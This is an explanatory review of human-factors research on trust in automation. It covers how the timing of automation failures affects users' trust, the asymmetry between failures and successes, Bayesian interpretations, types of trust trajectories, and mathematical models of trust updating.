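# How the timing of failures affects trust in automation, and how trust recovers

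## What trust in automation is and how its changes are measured

Trust in automation is a person's expectation that an automated system will do its task. Automation includes autopilots as well as programs that sort email or propose a diagnosis. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined this trust since the late 1980s, at first mostly among operators of industrial plants and later among pilots, drivers and people who take advice from software.

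Both too much and too little trust in automation can cause problems. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which much later work builds on, gives examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

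Few users know how often a system fails before they start using it, so they learn this by working with it. Their trust rises after successes and falls after failures, and by most accounts a failure changes it more than a success does. It is less clear whether the timing of failures affects trust, and how much lost trust later successes restore.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An agent is any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. By this definition, trust is hardly involved when a user can check an output at a glance or loses nothing if it is wrong. This has become the usual definition, and a quarter of the core articles in the field cite Lee and See's paper, according to the bibliometric review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research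 on Trust in AI* (2023).

The main competing definition comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention rather than an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two definitions, connects them by describing the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk. Someone may therefore give a program a low-risk task but not a high-risk one, even though their attitude towards it is the same. Experiments on failures mostly measure the attitude, usually on a rating scale.

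Reliance is the user's act of accepting the system's output, leaving the system in control or delegating a task to it. Reliability is the share of trials or tasks in which the system succeeds.

Suppose an office clerk who reads no Portuguese uses a translation program for letters from a Portuguese supplier. The program translates 95 of every 100 letters correctly, which is its reliability. Two of its failures happened in the clerk's first week, so he now expects it to get one letter in three wrong. His trust is low, but his reliance is complete, because he has no other way to read the letters and puts every one through the program. A colleague who reads Portuguese trusts the program highly but never uses it.

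Lee and See list several reasons why reliance may not follow trust. The user may be short of time, find that setting up the system takes more effort than it saves, or feel confident doing the job unaided. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, say that trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. They also point out that researchers often measure one and report the other. For example, in an experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, researchers defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction, while in one on university admissions, researchers used a questionnaire to measure trust.

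If users go on accepting a system's advice after it has failed, they may still trust it, or they may have no alternative, like the clerk. A lower trust rating does not show that anyone will stop using the system.

Trust can also be compared with what the system can actually do, and Lee and See call the match between the two calibration. They use the term temporal specificity for whether trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment or only over the long term. Trust ought to fall after a failure if the system has become worse, but there is little reason for it to fall far if a system that succeeds 95 times in 100 has had one of its five failures.

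### The standard experiment

In most laboratory studies of trust in automation, a participant does the same short task many times with the help of an automated aid. The experimenter decides beforehand how often the aid will be wrong and, if the study is about timing, on which trials. The participant normally knows that the aid is imperfect but not how imperfect.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, used a version that shows the parts clearly. Each participant looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, spent four minutes writing about famous people as a distraction, and then went through 40 recognition trials. On every trial:

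- two pictures appeared, and the participant chose the one seen before and rated how sure they were;
- the aid recommended the left or the right picture;
- the participant made a final choice and learned whether it was correct;
- the participant moved a slider between "I don't trust it at all" and "I trust it completely", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

Because there are only two pictures, a participant who learns whether the final choice was correct also knows whether the aid was correct. The aid gave correct advice on 70, 80 or 90 per cent of trials, depending on the group. The change in trust on a trial is the rating after that trial minus the rating after the previous one, which gives 39 changes per person.

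Other designs let participants hand over control to the automation. In an early experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), which Yang and colleagues describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to manual or automatic. The experimenters made a pump fail on trials 26 and 40. With this kind of set-up, they can measure reliance as well as trust by recording which controls a participant leaves on automatic. Where an aid gives numerical advice, researchers can measure reliance by "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the recommendation. Someone who guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way.

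An experimenter can isolate the effect of timing by giving two groups the same number of failures at different times. One group might have three failures in the first ten of 40 trials, and the other three in the last ten. Overall reliability is 92.5 per cent for both groups, so a difference in trust at the end has to come from when the failures occurred.

Experimenters also have to choose when to ask about trust. Yang and colleagues note that most earlier studies gave a questionnaire once, at the end. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) asked five times during a session. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), participants could move a trust slider whenever they liked while a robot worked through ten trials of four grasps each.

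### Running trust and end-of-run trust

Running trust is measured repeatedly during use, while end-of-run trust is measured once, after the interactions are over. The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same session, so researchers can't assume that end-of-run trust is the last point on the running trust curve.

One reason is arithmetical. A hypothetical user's trust starts at 60 on a 100-point scale, rises 2 points with every success and falls 10 with every failure. The user goes through ten trials with one failure, on either trial 2 or trial 9. The figures are invented, and the rule is simpler than the way any real user's trust changes.

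| | Failure on trial 2 | Failure on trial 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop at the failure | 10 | 10 |
| Average of the ten ratings | 60.2 | 68.6 |
| Last rating | 68 | 68 |

The average trust rating is lower after an early failure simply because more of the session follows it. An experimenter who uses the average will therefore conclude that the early failure did more harm, even if the last rating alone would suggest that timing made no difference. Anyone who claims that early failures hurt trust more needs to state which measure they used.

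Memory is another reason that ratings taken after every trial can differ from a single rating at the end. A user who rates trust after every trial can adjust the previous rating in light of the latest event, while a user who answers only at the end has to judge the whole session from memory. Suppose the aid failed on trial 2 and the user's trial-by-trial ratings dipped, then recovered by trial 7. When asked afterwards, the user might still think first of the early failure, or may have forgotten it after eight good trials.

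Psychologists call an order effect primacy when early events weigh more in the final judgment than later ones, and recency when later events weigh more. Both terms describe the final judgment, not the size of the drop in trust at the moment of failure, so an early failure can cause a steep drop and still have little effect on trust at the end.

Theorists disagree about which effect each kind of measurement should produce. According to the summary in Qiao and Lagnado's *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) held that in short, simple tasks people show recency when they judge step by step and primacy when they judge once at the end. In complex tasks they expected recency in both cases, because many items are hard to hold in mind and the latest are easiest to recall. Hastie and Park (1986), as reported by Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006), argued for something close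 to the reverse. They held that judgments made as the information arrives tend towards primacy, and judgments from memory towards recency. Neither theory is specifically about automation, and Qiao and Lagnado's own experiments deal with evidence in a criminal case.

If the way researchers ask about trust changes how people combine events, then having participants rate their trust on a slider after every trial affects the trust being measured. Participants who would have formed one overall impression may instead update their judgment after each trial.

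The instruments also differ. Yang and colleagues used a single slider during the task and two longer questionnaires after it. One questionnaire has 12 items, including whether the aid is deceptive, whether it is dependable and whether the participant is familiar with it. A 70 on the slider is not equivalent to a 70 on a questionnaire, so a difference between slider and questionnaire scores does not show that trust changed after the last trial.

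### Two claims about failures

Two claims recur in the literature. The first is that failures early in a person's experience with a system damage trust more than later failures do. The second is that trust falls fast and returns slowly. Lee and See's review contains an early form of both.

The early-failure claim and the slow-return claim are separate, though people often confuse them because, if a bad start does lasting harm, it seems to follow that lost trust is hard to win back. The early-failure claim compares two failures at different times, while the slow-return claim compares a failure with the successes that follow it. The slow-return claim has two parts: asymmetry, the finding that one failure lowers trust by more than one success raises it, and the speed and extent of trust recovery, which is the return of trust through later successes.

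The user in the table regains trust slowly, because one failure lowers the rating as much as five successes raise it. An early failure does not lower the final rating more than a late one, since that rating is 68 whenever the failure occurs.

The reverse is just as easy to construct. Suppose successes and failures count equally, but each trial moves trust a little less than the one before, as might happen when a user's opinion of a system settles. The first trial moves trust by 10 points up or down, the second by 9, and so on to 1 point on the tenth. A user who starts at 40 and meets one failure ends at 77 if it comes on trial 2 and at 91 if it comes on trial 9. The early failure lowers final trust much more, but trust recovers from it almost as fast as it fell, because the failure lowers trust by 9 points and the next success raises it by 8.

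Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the other. The claims also have different consequences for someone introducing a new system. If only the early-failure claim holds, a careful start helps a good deal, and later failures do fairly little harm to trust. If only the slow-return claim holds, a failure does serious harm whenever it happens, and postponing it has no lasting benefit.

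### Decision aids and AI agents

Most of these experiments use a decision aid or a simple controller. In each trial with an aid, it gives one recommendation, the participant accepts or rejects it, and feedback follows within seconds, so forty trials give the participant forty chances to learn whether the aid was right. An AI agent receives a goal and carries out many steps towards it. If asked to book a trip, it may search for flights, compare prices, fill in forms and pay, and the user may see only the ticket. The user may then have one chance to judge the agent after forty steps. The agent may have made a mistake and corrected it, or it may deliver a wrong result that looks right, and no experimenter is there to tell the user which happened.

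*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) draws a related distinction between using an automatic system and working alongside an autonomous one, and cautions that measures of trust in one must be adapted before they are applied to the other. Lee and See point out that people can observe automation that gathers information even when they do not rely on it, but can observe automation that carries out actions only while they rely on it. The laboratory aid shows its advice on every trial, whether or not the participant takes it, but a user who stops using an agent and does the work by hand sees no further successes that could rebuild trust.

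## How much one failure and one success change trust

Researchers who track trust as it changes usually find that one failure lowers it more than one success raises it, but their estimates of the difference vary widely. In one experiment a failure cancelled the gain from nearly three successes, and in another it cancelled the gain from about twenty. Some studies found the opposite, with people giving more weight to good performance than to bad.

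### Experiments with one or two failures

Much of this research builds on Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with the simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants completed 10 training and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. According to Yang and colleagues, trust increased slightly while the pumps worked and fell steeply after each of the two pump faults. Lee and Moray then built a statistical model that predicted each rating from the previous rating, the plant's output and whether a pump had failed.

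In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral thesis that also used a simulated pasteurisation plant, Lee (1992) found that the effects of faults on trust spread over several trials. The difference between the ratings just before and just after a fault may therefore capture only part of the loss.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Whenever something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, and if the student confirmed it, the aid also carried out the repair. Students could check the diagnosis first by opening the relevant gauges and history graphs.

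Two groups worked with the aid for two hours. One group received 20 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. Their trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the wrong diagnosis. The other group had the same session with an extra wrong diagnosis at the beginning. Their trust fell sharply after it, and Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the loss. The wrong diagnosis at the end lowered this group's trust again, but by less than the first one had.

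The figure of 20 is approximate because students rated their trust only about once every five diagnoses, before each block and at the end of the session. Part of the asymmetry may also come from the scale, since students already had fairly high trust in the aid after their training. A student who starts at 8 on a ten-point scale can gain only 2 points but can lose several times as many.

Lower trust after a failure can also make people more careful. Students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the gauges they needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent among those who had not. Across all four groups in the experiment, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail before accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Lee likewise found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

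### An experiment with up to twelve failures

A failure that occurs once or twice in a long session is also a surprise, which could explain why it has such a large effect. Yang and colleagues tested whether the asymmetry persists when failures are common. In their picture-recognition experiment with 75 people, the least reliable aid gave wrong advice on 12 of 40 trials.

The participant's first answer, the aid's advice and the participant's final answer could each be correct or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Yang and colleagues excluded two because they hardly ever occurred. For example, only one participant gave a wrong first answer, received wrong advice that agreed with it, and then switched to the correct picture. The average changes in trust for the other six, on the scale from 0 to 100, were as follows.

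| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | +1.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

On average, trust always rose after correct advice and fell after wrong advice. Yang and colleagues compared the two effects by pairing combinations in which the participant's own answers were the same and only the advice differed. When both of the participant's answers were correct, wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and correct advice raised it by 1.2. When both answers were wrong, the drop was 4.2 points and the rise was 1.6. The larger effect of wrong advice therefore does not depend on failures being rare, or on participants doing worse on the trials where the aid was wrong.

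The unweighted average of the three increases is about 1.6 points, and that of the three decreases is about 4.3, so one failure cancels nearly three successes. At these averages, trust would stay level if the aid were about 73 per cent reliable, because 73 successes add roughly as many points as 27 failures remove. Trust in a less reliable aid would gradually fall, even if the aid were right twice as often as it was wrong. This calculation is an illustration, not a finding of the experiment. It treats the combinations as equally common and assumes that the changes stay the same size, which can't be true for long on a scale that ends at 100.

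### The final outcome and the user's own ability

The same error by the aid lowered trust by different amounts, depending on what else happened in the trial. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary patients, Mark and Brian, who have the same symptoms. A diagnostic system wrongly concludes that neither needs a colonoscopy. Mark has good insurance and insists on one anyway, and his doctors find and remove growths in time. Brian can't afford one and develops cancer. Brian is likely to lose more trust in the system than Mark.

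Psychologists call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result when the result depended partly on other things. In the experiment, participants who first chose the correct picture and then received wrong advice lost 5.0 points of trust if their final answer was wrong and 3.7 if it was right. The difference was statistically significant but fairly small.

This comparison is limited because participants chose for themselves whether to follow the wrong advice. Those who gave up a correct answer may have been relying more heavily on the aid at that moment, and so had more trust to lose. Outcome bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment by Yang and colleagues does not rule out this alternative.

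When the aid's advice was correct, the increase in trust did not differ significantly by whether the participant's final answer was right. Trust rose by 1.9 points when the participant accepted the advice and was right, and by 1.6 when the participant rejected it and was wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be due to self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for good results and blame circumstances for bad ones. A participant who was right only because of the aid may not give it full credit.

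The change in trust also depended on whether the participant's first answer was right. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when that answer had been wrong, but by only 1.2 when the participant had already chosen the right picture. This is consistent with a contrast effect, in which people judge something differently because of what they compare it with. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the participant had been right (5.0 points against 4.2), but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .07).

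Two users' trust in an aid can therefore change at different rates even if it performs identically for both. Its successes would raise trust more for a user who often gets the task wrong, and its failures would probably lower trust more for an expert.

### Whether the asymmetry is a bias

Someone who draws the correct conclusions from the evidence may respond more strongly to a failure than to a success. Researchers often call this asymmetry negativity bias, but that name suggests that people overreact to failures.

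Suppose a user thinks a new aid is equally likely to have a success rate of 95 or 70 per cent. If it succeeds on the first task, the probability that its rate is 95 per cent rises from 50 to 58 per cent (0.95 divided by the sum of 0.95 and 0.70). If it fails, that probability drops to 14 per cent (0.05 divided by the sum of 0.05 and 0.30). A failure changes the probability more because it is six times as likely at the lower rate, while a success is likely at either rate. After one failure, it takes about six successes to bring the probability back to 50 per cent. These figures come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

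The user's estimate of the aid's reliability also falls more after a failure than it rises after a success. It begins at 82.5 per cent, halfway between the two possibilities, and rises to 84.4 per cent after a success or falls to 73.6 per cent after a failure. The fall is 4.7 times as large as the rise, and the user expects successes to be 4.7 times as common as failures. These ratios must match because, if the expected rises and falls did not balance, the user could predict which way the estimate would move and should have moved it already. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the rarer failures are expected to be, the more one failure should lower the estimate relative to the rise after a success.

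By this standard, the participants in Yang and colleagues' experiment did not overreact. On average, their trust fell 2.7 times as much after a failure as it rose after a success, which would be right for a user who expects the aid to succeed about 73 per cent of the time. Two of the three aids succeeded more often than that. The comparison is rough, because participants rated their trust on a slider and did not estimate the aid's reliability. The Bayesian account could also explain why one failure offset the trust gained from far more successes in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, where failures were much rarer, although the two experiments also differed in their tasks and in when participants rated their trust.

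A more direct test of the Bayesian account is to compare Yang and colleagues' three reliability groups. Under that account, once participants have learned how reliable their aid is, a failure should change trust nine times as much as a success in the 90 per cent group, but only 2.3 times as much in the 70 per cent group. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes, or on how much the changes differed between correct and wrong advice. This counts against the Bayesian account, and is what we would expect if people react to every failure in much the same way, whatever the aid's record.

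This evidence is not strong, however. The researchers chose the sample size assuming that any effect would be large, so they could have missed a moderate one. Participants in the 90 per cent group also saw only four failures each, some while they were still learning about the aid.

The ratings after the last trial suggest that the changes did differ between groups. The 70 per cent group experienced eight more failures and eight fewer successes than the 90 per cent group. If replacing a success with a failure lowered the final rating by 5.9 points (the average rise plus the average fall), groups that started with equal ratings would end about 47 points apart. Even the smallest changes in the table would put them 39 points apart. The actual ratings were 56.6 and 81.6, a gap of 25 points. Successes may have added less in the 90 per cent group because participants had come to expect them, as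 the Bayesian account predicts, or because high ratings had little room to rise. The data do not show which explanation is correct.

Outcome bias is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian account. Whether a participant follows wrong advice does not change how often the aid is wrong, so it should not affect the estimate of reliability. The contrast effect may be more reasonable. A pair of pictures that a participant gets wrong is probably difficult, and success on a difficult pair could be better evidence of a good aid than success on an easy one. However, participants did not know whether the same pairs were difficult for the aid.

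The asymmetry between failures and successes therefore does not by itself prove bias. To show that users overreact, an experimenter would need to ask them how reliable they expect the automation to be, then compare the change in their trust after a failure with the change that this expectation justifies.

### The asymmetry principle in research on risk

The asymmetry is also well known in research on public attitudes to hazards. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that conflicts over managing risks arise less from public ignorance than from distrust, which the political system and new technology amplify. In his work on nuclear energy, he found that negative events affected people's self-reported trust much more than positive events did. He attributed this to an asymmetry principle, that trust is much easier to destroy than to create.

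Other researchers found the same pattern with other hazards. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found it in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food (*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*). Conchie and Burns (2008) tested it with 393 student nurses (*Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*). Open communication about risks at work raised the nurses' trust in those who managed the risks, but a lack of communication lowered it more.

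Later studies also found limits to the principle. *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) found a weaker asymmetry for general information, such as a description of a policy, than for information about a specific event. The asymmetry was also weaker for less dangerous hazards. By analogy, people might react less strongly to a wrong film recommendation than to a wrong diagnosis, and reading that an aid is 90 per cent reliable might affect users differently from watching it fail.

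The type of error also affects trust. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, ran two experiments on eight types of event. They classified the events using signal detection theory, which distinguishes missing a real danger from raising a false alarm. Eiser and White, in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, identify a type of error that increases trust.

People's existing trust also affects how they interpret news. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys on the nuclear power and food supply industries. After both good and bad news, people who already distrusted an industry still trusted it less than people who had trusted it. In the nuclear power survey, distrustful people also found bad news more informative than good news. The Bayesian example would suggest the opposite, since someone who expects an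 industry to perform badly should learn little from another report that it has.

This evidence supports the asymmetry in automation only indirectly, because participants judged organisations from descriptions of events rather than using a system and seeing how well it worked. Good and bad news are also difficult to match in importance. An accident at a power station is a much bigger event than a month without one, so it might change trust more even if people gave equal weight to good and bad news. Yang and colleagues' experiment largely avoids this problem, because correct and wrong advice concerned the same simple choice between two pictures.

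### A positivity bias towards robots

Surdel, Bigman and colleagues (2024), in *Judging Robot Ability*, found an effect in the opposite direction. Across six studies, 2,660 participants played a competitive game against a robot and so learned what it could do. The researchers then measured both explicit impressions of the robot's competence, which participants reported when asked, and implicit impressions, which the researchers inferred from indirect measures.

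After forming a strong first impression, participants gave too much weight to evidence that the robot was competent. This positivity bias appeared in their explicit impressions but not in their implicit ones. The studies had far more participants than most experiments on trust in automation, so the result is hard to dismiss as a chance finding from a small sample.

The result from Surdel and colleagues does not directly contradict the experiments with decision aids, because they measured impressions of competence after the game rather than trust during use. Someone can think an opponent is highly competent without wanting to depend on it. The robot's good moves also hurt the player's position, which may have made them easier to notice and remember.

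On the Bayesian account, people can show a positivity bias when successes are rare. Suppose a robot solves hard puzzles either 5 or 30 per cent of the time, and an observer thinks both rates equally likely. One success raises the probability that the higher rate is the true one from 50 to 86 per cent, while one failure lowers it only to 42 per cent. If people expect little from a robot, a good performance may therefore change their minds more than a bad one. This could explain the result, but Surdel and colleagues' findings neither confirm nor exclude it.

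In these studies, even occasional odd actions by the robot affected people's explicit impressions of it, but their implicit impressions changed only if the unexpected behaviour was moderately common. A trust rating is an explicit judgment, so it may fall after a single failure even though the user's less deliberate impression of the system stays the same.

### Different types of trust trajectory

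People can also differ widely in how strongly they react. In Yang and colleagues' data, trust fell by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points after wrong advice, with a standard deviation of 4.2 to 4.6. Some participants must therefore have reacted very little, and others much more strongly than average.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, studied these differences in a longer experiment. The 130 participants searched photographs from drones for possible threats while keeping a drifting circle in the centre of another display, and they could see only one display at a time. At the start of each of the 100 trials, an automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear", and participants could follow it or switch displays to check. After each trial they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it. The detector was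 right on 62 to 70 per cent of trials, depending on the group, and most of its errors were false alarms.

The researchers fitted a model to each person's ratings. In the model, each success adds a weight to the person's good experience with the detector, each failure adds a weight to the bad experience, and trust is the good experience divided by the total. They then grouped participants by their average trust and by how closely the model matched their ratings.

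| Type | People | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Typical error of the model, in points of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 5.7 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 6.4 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 24.3 |
| All participants | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 | 7.8 |

For the largest group of participants, a success changed trust more than a failure did. The average for all participants suggests the opposite because it includes the 25 disbelievers, for whom a failure counted about 15 times as much as a success.

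A failure can lower trust more than a success raises it, even when successes have the larger weight. The Bayesian decision makers started with trust of about 64 points out of 100, so trust had more room to fall than to rise. With the group's average values, a first success would raise trust by about 0.22 points and a first failure would lower it by about 0.33. Most participants may therefore have lost somewhat more trust after a failure than they gained after a success, even though they gave failures no extra weight.

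Disbelievers had very low trust from the beginning, at about 18 points by the same calculation. Like the distrustful people in the survey on nuclear power, they gave bad news a lot of weight even though they should have expected it. They followed the detector without checking on 18 per cent of trials, compared with 42 per cent for the Bayesian decision makers. The extra checking did not make them significantly better at detecting threats, and they scored lower on the tracking task. The oscillators' ratings rose and fell so much that the model fitted them poorly, so the weights it gave for this group mean little.

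Other experiments have produced similar groupings. Chung and Yang report that two earlier studies, in which the automation was 70 to 90 per cent reliable, found the same three types. Liu and colleagues divided people who rode in an automated vehicle into a confident group and a sceptical group. The confident group trusted the vehicle more at first, and their trust fell more slowly after it performed badly.

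Chung and Yang used seven personal characteristics to predict a person's type, and so how strongly that person would react to a failure. Their predictions were 70 per cent accurate, the same as if they had assigned everyone in the sample to the most common type, since 91 of the 130 participants were Bayesian decision makers. The types did differ in some of these characteristics. Disbelievers tended to score higher on neuroticism and to expect less benefit from automated systems, while oscillators tended to be more extraverted.

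## What different updating rules predict about timing

The effect of a failure's timing depends on how quickly the influence of each event fades as new events follow. Asymmetry alone does not make an early failure worse than a late one. Researchers have written several rules for this fading as equations, so each rule's predictions can be calculated.

### One failure in ten tasks

Suppose a user gives a system ten tasks and learns after each one whether it succeeded. The system fails either the first task or the last and succeeds at the other nine. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.80. The user updates trust by one of three rules.

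- **Beta model.** The user keeps a running total of good experience, *a*, and of bad experience, *b*, and trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*). At the start *a* is 4 and *b* is 1. A success adds 1 to *a*, and a failure adds 3 to *b*.
- **Fixed-rate updating.** A success closes 10 per cent of the gap between current trust and 1. A failure removes 30 per cent of current trust.
- **Falling-rate updating.** The first task has the same effect as under fixed-rate updating, but the user then divides both percentages by the number of the task. On the tenth task, a success closes 1 per cent of the gap and a failure removes 3 per cent of trust.

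| Rule | Failure first: trust after the failure | Failure first: trust after ten tasks | Failure last: trust before the failure | Failure last: trust after ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta model | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Fixed rate | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Falling rate | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Under all three rules, a failure lowers trust much more than a success raises it. From the starting level of 0.80, it lowers trust 9 times as much under the Beta model and 12 times as much under the other two. These ratios are invented, but they lie within the range that experiments have found. Yet the early failure does more lasting harm only under the falling-rate rule. Under the fixed-rate rule the late failure does more harm, and under the Beta model the order makes no difference to final trust.

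### The Beta model

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) introduced the Beta model, which Chung and Yang later used to sort people into types. The model represents a person's trust as a beta distribution, a probability distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, and uses its average, *a*/(*a* + *b*), as the predicted rating. It has four parameters for each person: the starting values of *a* and *b*, the amount each success adds to *a*, and the amount each failure adds to *b*.

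After any number of tasks, *a* is its starting value plus the number of successes times the success step, and *b* is its starting value plus the number of failures times the failure step. The order of successes and failures doesn't affect either value. In the example, both users end with *a* = 13 and *b* = 4, so *a*/(*a* + *b*) is 13/17, or about 0.76.

The immediate drop does depend on timing. The early failure lowers trust by 30 points out of 100 and the late one by only 16, because by then the user weighs the failure against more experience. Guo and Yang likewise write that a first failure may lower trust substantially while a later one may not. An experimenter who measured only final trust would miss this difference, because final trust is the same in both cases.

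Guo and Yang also derive when a failure changes trust more than a success, which depends on current trust as well as on the two steps. With steps of 1 and 3 and the example's starting amount of experience, a failure has the larger effect whenever trust is above about 0.31. With equal steps, the threshold would be 0.50. Among the 39 people whose ratings they analysed, the failure step was generally larger than the success step.

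Ignoring the order of events is sensible if the system's reliability never changes, because old results are then as informative as new ones. Guo and Yang assume constant reliability and list this among the limitations of their model. If reliability does change, the model adapts slowly. After 100 successes in a row, a user's predicted trust is 0.99. If the system then failed every time, predicted trust would take 23 failures to fall below 0.60.

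### Fixed-rate updating

Under fixed-rate updating, two failures would be enough. The user keeps responding to new events as strongly as on the first day, so the effect of old events fades.

In the example, trust falls to 0.56 after the early failure, and the next success raises it to 0.60. This gain of 0.044 is more than twice the 0.02 that a success would have added at 0.80, because trust is now further from 1. After nine successes, trust is back to 0.83, slightly above where it began. The late failure removes 30 per cent of trust when trust is higher, and no successes follow it.

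This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Let *g* be the share of the gap that a success closes and *l* the share of trust that a failure removes. Swapping a failure with the success right after it lowers trust after the pair by exactly *g* × *l*, whatever trust was before, which in the example is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. Moving the failure from first place to last takes nine such swaps. Later successes shrink the effect of the earlier swaps, so together the nine produce the difference of 0.18 in the table.

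Fixed-rate updating produces recency even if the two shares are equal, because the product *g* × *l* is still positive. If a failure removed only 10 per cent of trust, the user would end at 0.89 after the early failure and 0.83 after the late one. Making failures count for more widens this difference and so moves the prediction further from the claim that early failures hurt more.

Lee and Moray's model of trust in the pasteurisation plant, the oldest in this field, has the same property. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* gives its general form:

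Trust(*t*) = φ₁ Trust(*t*−1) + A₁ Performance(*t*) + A₁φ₂ Performance(*t*−1) + A₂ Fault(*t*) + A₂φ₃ Fault(*t*−1) + *a*(*t*)

Here *t* is the trial number. The first term carries over part of the previous trust rating. The two performance terms add the effect of how well the plant ran on this trial and the one before, and the two fault terms do the same for pump faults. A₁ and A₂ set the size of these effects, φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the previous trial's performance and fault still matter, and *a*(*t*) is random variation. Because faults have their own terms, a fault can lower trust by more than the lost output would explain.

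The coefficient φ₁ determines how quickly the effect of a fault on trust fades. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, report that Lee and Moray found a value of 0.5 for what they call the inertia of trust, and that it fitted the data well. Suppose φ₁ is 0.5 and a fault lowers trust by 2 points on the ten-point scale. Leaving out the terms for the previous trial, the loss is 1 point after one trial, half a point after two, and less than a hundredth of a point after nine. A fault on the first of ten trials would therefore barely affect the last rating, while a fault on the tenth would lower it by the full 2 points.

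Although Lee and Moray's equation is asymmetric, the same arithmetic means that trust always returns to its earlier level once the faults stop and performance is back to normal.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a "switched linear" model, which applies one of several simple equations depending on the situation. Its structure is close to that of the fixed-rate rule in the example, which applies one equation after a success and another after a failure. In the model, trust can respond differently to good and bad performance, and each supervisor has their own coefficients.

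### Falling learning rates

People do seem to react less as they get used to a system. In *The More You Know*, a study of highly automated driving, Kraus et al. (2019) describe early trust as vague and quick to change, and say it stabilises with further use. Yang and colleagues count this stabilisation among the basic properties of trust.

Trust is easy to change early on, so an early failure lowers it a lot, but the successes that soon follow also raise it a lot. Whether an early failure has a greater effect on final trust than a later one depends on how fast the user's reactions weaken. Under the Beta model, for example, trust stabilises, but the order of failures and successes makes no difference.

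This is easiest to see with a single learning rate, the share of the distance between current trust and the latest result that the user covers after each task. Let xₜ be 1 if task t succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let rₜ be the learning rate on that task. Trust after the task is

Tₜ = (1 − rₜ)Tₜ₋₁ + rₜxₜ

Task t enters trust with a weight of rₜ. Every later task then shrinks that weight, because the user keeps only part of the old level of trust. After n tasks, the weight of task t is

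wₜ = rₜ(1 − rₜ₊₁)(1 − rₜ₊₂) … (1 − rₙ)

An early event therefore has one advantage, a higher learning rate when it happens, and one disadvantage, more later events to dilute it. The two cancel out for neighbouring tasks when rₜ(1 − rₜ₊₁) = rₜ₊₁. Dividing both sides by rₜrₜ₊₁ turns this into

1/rₜ₊₁ = 1/rₜ + 1

Every task has the same weight if the denominator of the learning rate goes up by exactly one each time, as in 1/10, 1/11, 1/12. This rate is 1/t, where t is the number of tasks so far plus the number of tasks the user's initial opinion is worth. A constant rate gives recency, because each new task dilutes the weight of earlier ones and the rate doesn't fall to offset this. A rate that falls faster than 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 gives primacy, as in the example's falling-rate rule, where the share of the gap that a success closes goes 1/10, 1/20, 1/30.

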